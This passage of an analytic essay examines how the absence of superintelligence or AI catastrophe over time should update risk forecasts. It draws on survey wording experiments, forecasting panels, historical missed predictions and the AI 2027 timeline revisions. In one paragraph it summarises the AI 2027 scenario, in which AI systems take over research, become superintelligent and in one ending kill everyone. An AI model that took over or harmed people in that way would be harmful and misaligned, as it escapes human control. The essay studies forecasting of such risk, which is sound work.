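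This pattern depends on how the search works. A professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time learns less from each failure. After four failures, the chance that the letter is in her desk is still 0.70, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 0.10 to 0.088. Her search is like waiting for an invention that, if it is possible at all, has a constant hazard. AI research would look more like the orderly search if researchers were crossing obstacles off a short list, and more like the professor's if progress depended on a lucky idea that could come in any year. Nobody knows how many possibilities AI researchers would have to search.

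Most people find these problems hard. None of the 61 students in the main experiment got all three numbers right for either kind of question, and only 12 saw that the long-term chance falls while the short-term chance rises. In about two-thirds of their answers, the students assumed that one of these chances stays fixed. One insisted, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

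Drawing the two locked drawers helped another group, in which 18 of 54 students solved the desk problem. But none of the 54 then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a late-night bus that may have stopped running. In a third group, of 109 students, 56% of the answers to the desk problem were right, but again nobody solved the bus problem. Waiting for superintelligence is more like waiting for a bus than searching a desk, which is a reason to do the arithmetic before deciding how the wait so far changes the probability.

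### What a century without arrival would show

The calculation for the desk works for any forecast. At the start, the forecaster's probability has three parts: F(t) for arrival within t years, q − F(t) for arrival later than that, and 1 − q for no arrival ever. If t years pass without arrival, only the last two parts are left. They add up to 1 − F(t), so the new probability that arrival ever happens is

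P(ever, given no arrival by t) = (q − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For the desk, q is 0.8 and the first four drawers account for 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, as before. The result can never be higher than q, so years without arrival don't make eventual arrival more probable unless people learn something else during those years.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the chance that a dangerous superintelligence ever arrives at 90%. Ana thinks that if it comes, the wait will follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, which is what a constant hazard produces. Ben spreads his 90% evenly over the next thousand years. The table shows what each should believe if nothing arrives and they learn nothing else.

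| Years without arrival | Ana: ever | Ana: next year | Ben: ever | Ben: next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.0% | 90% | 0.090% |
| 10 | 87% | 2.8% | 90% | 0.091% |
| 30 | 77% | 2.5% | 90% | 0.092% |
| 100 | 24% | 0.8% | 89% | 0.099% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.04% | 88% | 0.110% |

After a century without arrival, Ana's probability that dangerous AI will eventually arrive has dropped from 90% to 24%, while Ben's has dropped by only one point. Ana had given 87% to arrival within that century and Ben only 9%, so the wait is strong evidence against her view and almost none against his. Ben's probability of arrival in the next year rises slightly, as the chance for the next drawer does when someone opens the drawers in order.

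Real forecasters disagreed in a similar way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records. The median probability that AI will do humanity severe harm within a thousand years was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. The worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. The median year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

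If the harm has not happened by 2100, sceptics could end up with higher estimates than worried forecasters. Suppose a worried forecaster had given the harm a 40% chance, with 30 of those percentage points falling before 2100, and a sceptic had given it a 30% chance, spread evenly over the thousand years. By the formula, her estimate would drop to 14% and his only to 28%. In practice, both would also have learned a great deal about AI by then, which might matter more than the absence of harm.

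An online transcript of the chapter by Falk and colleagues quotes a simple 2012 model by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that accounts for the years already passed without machine intelligence. They imagined tossing a coin of unknown bias every year since 1956, when a Dartmouth College summer workshop launched AI as a field, to decide whether machine intelligence would arrive that year. Fifty-six years without success would be unsurprising if the annual chance were 1%, but would have a probability of only 0.3% if it were 10%.

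By 2026 the wait for a superintelligence had lasted 70 years. If the annual chance of arrival were a constant 10%, the probability of waiting that long would be about 0.06%, whereas at 1% it would be about even. The evidence barely distinguishes an average wait of 200 years from one of two million, since 70 years without success is likely in both cases. This suggests that the model is more useful for ruling out a high constant annual chance than for predicting whether superintelligence will come.

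The coin model also assumes that arrival was as likely in 1960 as it is now. Someone who thinks that superintelligence needs far more computing power than anyone had in the twentieth century would assign those decades a hazard of almost zero. On that view, most of the 70 years without superintelligence are almost no evidence against its arriving later, because it was unlikely to arrive then anyway. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a starting point, for people to revise using other evidence.

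A forecaster can treat each year as the toss of a coin with unknown bias and apply Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes at the start that every possible bias is equally likely, and after n failures it gives the next toss a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 70 years without a superintelligence, the chance for the next year is 1 in 72. The chance keeps falling with each failure, but so slowly that success is certain in the long run. This certainty follows from the rule's starting assumption, which gives zero probability to success being impossible. A forecaster who thinks that superintelligence may be impossible has to add that possibility separately.

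### Forecasts that the passing years cannot weaken

If q is exactly 1, the formula gives (1 − F(t))/(1 − F(t)), which is still 1. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust makes him more confident about the next one, and he remains certain that the pearl is in one of them. He finds it in the last bust, but if that had been empty too, he would have had to admit that he was wrong. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will come eventually never reaches that point, because the prediction has no deadline.

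Even a tiny initial doubt makes a large difference. If Ana had started at 99.9% instead of 90%, with the same timing, her probability would have fallen to 97% after a century without arrival and 56% after two. If she had started at 100%, it would have stayed at 100% however many centuries passed.

For this reason it matters whether the last part of a forecast means "much later" or "never". Kokotajlo's four figures add up to 100%. If all of the final 24% stands for later arrival, the chance of eventual arrival would still be 100% after two presidential terms without it. If 4 of those 24 points stood for "never", the chance would fall from 96% to 89% over the same period.

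The effect is larger over a longer period. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80% interval for the wait is 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance beyond a century. If half of this 10% meant "never", a century without arrival would cut the chance of "ever" from 95% to 50%. A median and an 80% interval don't show how a forecaster divides that last 10% between "later" and "never", but this split determines the chance that remains after a century.

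The formula can't give an answer for a forecast with no timing, such as Irving's undated 50%. By 2036, if everyone is still alive, his figure should be almost zero if he had expected nearly all the danger before then, but still about 50% if he had expected nearly all of it afterwards. Survival alone would take it below 10%, the bottom of his range, only after a period to which he had assigned more than 44 of his 50 percentage points. Whether ten or fifty safe years should reassure him depends on how he spreads those points over time.

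Some researchers doubt that a single probability is the right way to express this kind of uncertainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and recommends giving two numbers, called belief and plausibility. It uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, which counts only the side known to have one, and the plausibility is 4/6, which counts every side that could have one.

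A forecaster could use the same method for AI and report, say, a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 60% that a dangerous superintelligence will arrive by 2036. This would be more candid than giving a precise figure with no idea how to choose one. But the wider the gap between the two numbers, the less anyone can learn from the outcome. A decade without arrival would be only weak evidence against a forecast of 5% but fairly strong evidence against one of 60%, so it would be hard to say how much it counts against a forecaster who gave both.

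### Scoring a forecast after its deadline

A deadline lets people score a probability such as 10%, although neither outcome can refute it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, as Geoffrey Hinton did, and another gives 1%. The first then gives a 90% chance of a decade without catastrophe, and the second gives 99%. If no catastrophe happens, this multiplies the odds that the first had the better forecast by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now put the chance that the first had the better forecast at 48%.

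If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, their dispute is unlikely to be settled by 2036. A catastrophe would multiply the odds in favor of the first forecaster by ten, though there might be no survivors to do the calculation. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the second forecaster would take about 250 safe years, with both repeating their estimates every decade.

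The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. After a decade without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave one a 10% chance scores 0.01, and a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001. After a catastrophe, they would score 0.81 and 0.98. These scores become informative when averaged over many forecasts. If a weather forecaster says "10%" on 300 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 of them. Someone who predicts human extinction can't build up such a record.

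Bolder forecasts are easier to test. Turner put the probability at one in three, and a safe decade would multiply the odds that this forecast is right, rather than the 1% forecast, by 0.67. For Hinton's forecast, the multiplier would be 0.91.

Claims about AI's abilities can be bolder still. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI systems would "almost certainly" amount to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, and no such systems exist by the end of 2030, the odds favoring Amodei's view over that of someone who had said 50% would fall tenfold. Five years could then shift the odds as much as about 250 years would in the dispute over catastrophe, though people would first have to agree on whether such systems existed.

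Ord worries that people mistakenly treat a missed date as a refutation. He observes that when a forecaster names a year, most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year for expert-level AI to arrive, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. If it hasn't, the odds favoring his forecast over that of a rival who had given 5% would be multiplied by 0.73/0.95, or about 0.77.

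## Surveys that ask the same question with and without a time limit

Adding a deadline to a question about a disaster should lower people's estimates or leave them unchanged, because a disaster can't be more likely to happen within a century than to happen at all. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts came close to testing this. It asked one group of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar, without a time limit, and asked another group about the same outcome within the next 100 years.

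AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. Their answers date from late 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed, but the effect of the wording is still worth studying.

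### Three wordings of the extinction question

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts gave about half the respondents an undated question about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter saw the same question with "within the next 100 years" at the end, a version AI Impacts added that year. The remaining quarter saw an undated question about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only one of the three wordings, according to its *FAQ*.

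The table shows the answers. The last column comes from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 41% |
| Loss of control, no date | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 points | 10% | 51% |

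The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with the time limit than without it. Two random groups would differ a little even if they had answered the same question. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is √(23.0²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) here, or about 1.1 points. If the time limit had no effect, a gap of 1.8 points or more in either direction would appear in about one survey in eleven.

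The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points, so chance could explain the gap, but the time limit could also have had a larger effect than the one observed. At the top of that range, respondents would be placing about a quarter of the total risk more than 100 years away.

Both medians are 5%, but that doesn't show that the time limit had no effect, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If hardly anyone chooses a figure between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%. In the undated group 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 41% in the 100-year group. In the loss-of-control group 51% did, and the median was 10%.

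The gap between 47% and 41% is harder to explain by chance. It is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would appear only once or twice in a hundred surveys if the time limit had no effect. However, comparing means, medians and shares gives three opportunities to find a difference, so this is modest evidence that the time limit lowered some people's answers.

The low response rate affects the comparison between wordings less than the estimates themselves. If alarmed researchers were more likely to take part, they would have raised the averages of all three groups, because the survey assigned the wordings at random. The *FAQ* also notes that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

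Even the dated wording is partly open-ended, because it includes "permanent" disempowerment. The extinction part of the question will have a definite answer at the 2123 deadline, but the disempowerment part will have one only if people are still running the world. If machines are running it by then, nobody will be able to tell whether the arrangement is permanent, since people might regain power in 2300.

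### Why the gap might be small

One explanation is that respondents thought nearly all the danger lay within a century. The mean answer with the time limit was 14.4%, which is 89% of the 16.2% mean without it. This explanation would fit the same AI Impacts survey's results on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues combined respondents' answers into a single forecast, which gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. Someone who expects HLMI around then, and thinks it will either destroy humanity fairly soon afterwards or not at all, has little reason to give different answers for "within 100 years" and "ever".

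Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the time limit. A person asked about extinction might turn a general feeling of worry into a number, and so give much the same answer for ten years as for a hundred.

Respondents might also have assumed a time limit when the question had none. Most of them had already given dates or probabilities for the automation of human work, so they may have read "future AI advances" as advances in the coming decades. In that case, both groups answered nearly the same question.

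The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict a small gap. Each respondent saw only one wording, so nobody knows how any of them would have answered another. The 89% could also be an average over people who think very differently. If half the respondents ignored the time limit and the other half put 78% of the danger within a century, the result would still be 89%.

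A shorter limit, such as five years, would have shown more clearly whether respondents took the limit into account. The combined forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2027, so respondents who expected the danger to come with HLMI should have given a much lower figure for the next five years than for the next hundred. Those who ignored the limit would have given about the same figure for both. Keeping the 100-year limit and adding respondents would be a poor alternative, because AI Impacts would have needed about 2,600 people for each wording to detect a true gap of 1.8 points four times out of five. That is nearly twice its whole sample for the two wordings together.

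Another result from the survey casts doubt on whether all the danger should fall within a century. AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when every human occupation would become fully automatable, which sounds much like HLMI. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, seven years before the 100-year limit ends. Anyone who accepts that forecast and thinks extinction requires such machines should place a large part of the danger after the limit.

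Grace and colleagues don't know why the two forecasts are almost 70 years apart. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents to the occupations question weren't. The occupations group had also just considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation look harder. But whichever forecast is closer to what AI researchers believe, not all of them can be relying on an early arrival date when they put most of the danger in this century.

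### Other changes of wording had larger effects

The general wording covers every disaster that the loss-of-control wording covers, as well as others, such as people using AI to destroy themselves without losing control of it. A consistent person should therefore give the loss-of-control question a probability no higher than the one they give the general question.

The average answer to the loss-of-control question was instead 3.2 points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The change should only have been able to lower the answers, but it raised them by more than the 100-year limit lowered them.

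This weakens an inference in the *FAQ*, where Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that if the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% within 100 years, the risk for all time must be at least 5%. That is correct for consistent estimates, but the loss-of-control result shows that average answers from different groups aren't always consistent, so answers to one wording don't reliably show how people would have answered another. The inference isn't needed here, because the median answer to the undated question was also 5%.

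Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long run, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, received 9% on average. The lack of a deadline and the assumption that HLMI will exist should both make high answers more likely, but the mean was 7.2 points lower than for the undated extinction question. That difference is four times as large as the one between the undated and 100-year wordings. Respondents may have given less to the worst outcome because they had to divide 100% among five, most of them not terrible. Some may also have counted a permanent loss of human power as bad rather than extremely bad.

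Answers also depended on whether the question supplied dates or probabilities. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a list of future years and asked how likely HLMI was by each. It gave the other half a list of probabilities and asked in how many years HLMI would become that likely. Both methods should produce the same curve, but the group given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the group given probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two methods equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

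Grace and colleagues report that a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among college graduates. Before estimating the danger from AI, some of the graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000. They also had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who saw no examples.

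The *FAQ* replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result and that AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would also be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. These points are a reasonable defence of the 5% median, but they help less in comparing two wordings whose results differ by only a couple of percentage points.

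### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people responded, about 10% of those invited, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the extinction question with no time limit, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

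The median had doubled in a little over a year, while the mean had risen by only 2.1 points. The median could double without a large change of opinion because 47% of the undated group had already answered 10% or more in 2023. A rise of three or four percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Portfolio reports only an average of 18.2% across all three versions, with no separate result for the 100-year wording. If half the respondents again saw the undated wording, the other half must have averaged about 18.1%. That half would combine responses to the loss-of-control wording, which drew higher answers in 2023, and the 100-year wording, which drew lower ones, so its average doesn't show whether the time limit had any effect this time.

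The effect may shrink over the years. According to Portfolio, the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. As the expected date gets closer, more of the years after it fall within the next century. A 100-year limit would then exclude less of the danger, even for respondents who carefully took the limit into account.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put the undated question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo such published opinions.

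Kauk did not test any wording with a deadline, though that experiment would be easy to run on language models. An experimenter could ask the same model both versions in separate conversations, whereas a person would remember the first question when answering the second. The results would show how models respond to a time limit, but they would be poor evidence of how AI researchers respond to one, since a model might have learned the published averages for both wordings.

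### Asking the same people about several dates

AI researchers give different probabilities for different time spans when asked about both together. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts told about 300 respondents to assume that HLMI exists and asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 20% and 80%. Another group of about 280 estimated the chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within the same periods after HLMI. Their median answers were 10% and 60%.

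These respondents clearly considered the time limit, but it is less clear whether they allowed enough for the longer span. If an event that hasn't yet happened has a 20% chance of happening in each two-year period, its chance over thirty years is 96%, well above the 80% they gave. If the chance is 10% every two years, the chance over thirty is 79%, not 60%. Someone might sensibly give the lower figures because she thinks a speed-up that hasn't come soon after HLMI may never come, but someone who adjusted too little for the extra 28 years would give similar figures.

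People shown both time spans also find it hard to overlook the difference. The results therefore show that researchers can take time into account, but they don't show that the group who saw only "within the next 100 years" did so.

The Forecasting Research Institute went further in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by asking about three deadlines. The participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

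In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters it surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the event as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians.

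| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The deadline makes a large difference in every row. The 2022 superforecasters thought the catastrophe was about 200 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030, and even the 2026 experts thought it was about 17 times as likely. Their estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, so a report of either figure is accurate only if it includes the year.

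Superforecasters' figure for 2100 hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, but their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though about half the time until 2030 had passed. Asking only about the whole century would not have revealed that rise. But the groups in the two years were not the same people, and the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 fell by more than half, so the table is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

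The tournament also had a question about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Most of the difference between that 3% and the 14.4% from the AI Impacts survey comes from comparing a median with a mean. The survey's median for the next 100 years was 5%, for an outcome that included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

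None of these panel forecasts shows what the participants would say if the question had no deadline. The 2026 experts' figures imply a nearly steady risk, between 0.06 and 0.09 percentage points a year in each of the three periods, but an expert could give the same three answers and hold very different views about whether the catastrophe will ever happen. If the annual chance stayed at about 0.06% after 2100, the total would reach 48% by 3100 and approach certainty after that. If the annual chance halved every 50 years from 2100 on, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens would be about 9%. If the danger ended in 2100, it would be 5%.

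Leaving out the deadline can also hide a disagreement. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues studied worried forecasters and sceptics for the institute. The two groups gave fairly similar forecasts over a thousand years but expected the harm at very different times. An undated question might make two such groups look almost in agreement, even though their answers about this century would be far apart. The thousand-year question covered more than extinction, so comparing its results with an estimate of extinction by 2100 would change the event as well as the period.

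Calendar dates are also an imperfect measure of how much AI development a forecast covers. Insider.gr reports that optimists and pessimists in the 2026 study both roughly doubled their estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress in AI. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how dangerous each stage will be and still give different figures for 2050, because one expects more stages by then.

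### From "80% before 2100" to a chance by 2050

Another 2026 forecast from the panel is about the arrival of AGI, which need not be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that can handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, to a high professional standard, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

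The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they don't mean that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050.

Multiplying 80% by 50% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

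These results are approximate because they combine medians, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 24% and 86%, and the median of those is 30%. Working out how far the real panel's median is from 40% would require the individual answers.

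In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had answered a similar question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Their median estimates were 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The 2026 estimate for the end of the century is close to that, at 80%, but the estimate for about 2050 is roughly twice as high as before. The comparison is loose because Bostrom and a panel majority might apply different standards. It does suggest that forecasters can come to expect AGI much sooner while barely changing the chance they give it of arriving this century.

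Both questions are about what somebody will say, so they are easier to settle than a question about AGI itself, but the answers are also easier to misreport. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected to how the institute had described the answers to an earlier question. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute had presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and it corrected the wording after the complaint. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow could have given the same answer if she expected 23% of her colleagues to disagree with her in 2030.

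The 80% for AGI is likewise the chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. The remaining 20% includes the chances that AGI arrives in the twenty-second century, that it never arrives, and that it arrives before 2100 but the panel can't agree that it has. To get the experts' probability that AGI will ever exist, someone would have to ask them how they divide that 20%.

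## Predictions and bets whose deadlines passed or moved

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. At the end of 1985 no machine could drive a taxi or clean a hotel room, so he was wrong. But his prediction also implied the weaker claim that machines will eventually be able to do any human work, and nothing that happened by 1985 contradicted that.

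Simon had missed a deadline before. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, provided the rules let it compete. By 1968 no computer had come close. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, 29 years after the deadline, so the prediction would have been more or less true if it had not set a date.

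A missed deadline can still weaken the undated claim if both depend on the same argument. Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and they expected similar methods to extend quickly to much harder problems. When that didn't happen, anyone who believed in machines of general ability only because of those early programs no longer had a reason to. The failure did little to weaken a different argument for such machines, which is that the brain is a physical system that engineers might one day imitate.

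### An earthquake eleven years late

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast the next one for around 1988. The US Geological Survey gave it a 95% chance of coming before 1993, but it didn't come until September 2004.

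The miss was strong evidence against the forecasters' idea that earthquakes on the fault came at fairly regular intervals. If an earthquake were equally likely in any year, at the average rate of one every 22 years, there would have been a 69% chance of none in the eight years from 1985. The official forecast implied a 5% chance, so the miss multiplied the odds in favour of the constant-rate view by about 14.

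Hardly anyone concluded in 1993 that Parkfield would never have another such earthquake. The two sides of the fault were still moving past each other and building up strain in the rock. When the earthquake finally came, it had the forecast magnitude and broke the forecast stretch of the fault, where scientists had installed instruments to record it.

The undated claim about Parkfield rested on six earlier earthquakes and a measurable cause, neither of which depended on the predicted date. Nobody has seen a dangerous superintelligence, so a forecaster who misses a date for AI has less evidence that it will eventually arrive.

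### Twenty years away, whenever anyone asks

Simon's choice of twenty years was common. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) selected the 95 predictions that gave a time for AI's arrival from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They reduced each to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their forecast waits were similar to those in the rest.

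One explanation Armstrong and Sotala discuss is that such a date is convenient for researchers, near enough to make their work look relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong at the current stage of their careers. They also tested a popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

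In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their study's spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, but they took it to show whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong sorted the predictors again and found that 36% of all the predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. The clustering remains after the correction, but it is much weaker among the other AI researchers, whose opinion most readers would want.

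Polls give a mixed picture too. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat the observation that predictions gather around 25 years ahead whenever they are made, and their own respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040. But they also reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". The difference may arise because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction, while polls also include people who would never have volunteered one.

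These predictions also come mostly from different people. If one researcher said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1990, and another said in 2005 that it would arrive in 2025, neither moved a deadline. To see a deadline move, one has to follow the same forecasters over several years.

### How the dates behind *AI 2027* moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors have recorded their changes of mind more fully than most forecasters. In their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and improve themselves until they are superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the systems kill everyone by the middle of 2030.

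According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period of rapid AI self-improvement, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. So in April 2025 he did not think it was more likely than not to happen by 2027. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely single year can come well before the median, since much of the remaining probability may be spread thinly over later decades.

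Around the end of 2025, the team published a new forecasting model with later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. It added that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity.

The team, called the AI Futures Project, thought that coverage of this kind exaggerated the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one. It adds that several had treated the default output of the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved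 from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

The same post lists beliefs they held in April 2025 and still held, including that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built". The dates in the post could move by years without affecting that belief, because it has no date.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, replied that progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted on the measure that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. A member of the AI 2027 team answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which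 is relevant to how useful AI is but doesn't answer the point about research.

Forecasts began to move earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After METR revised its method and tested newer systems, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

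In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now estimated the date in three ways, using METR's task lengths, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar answers. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

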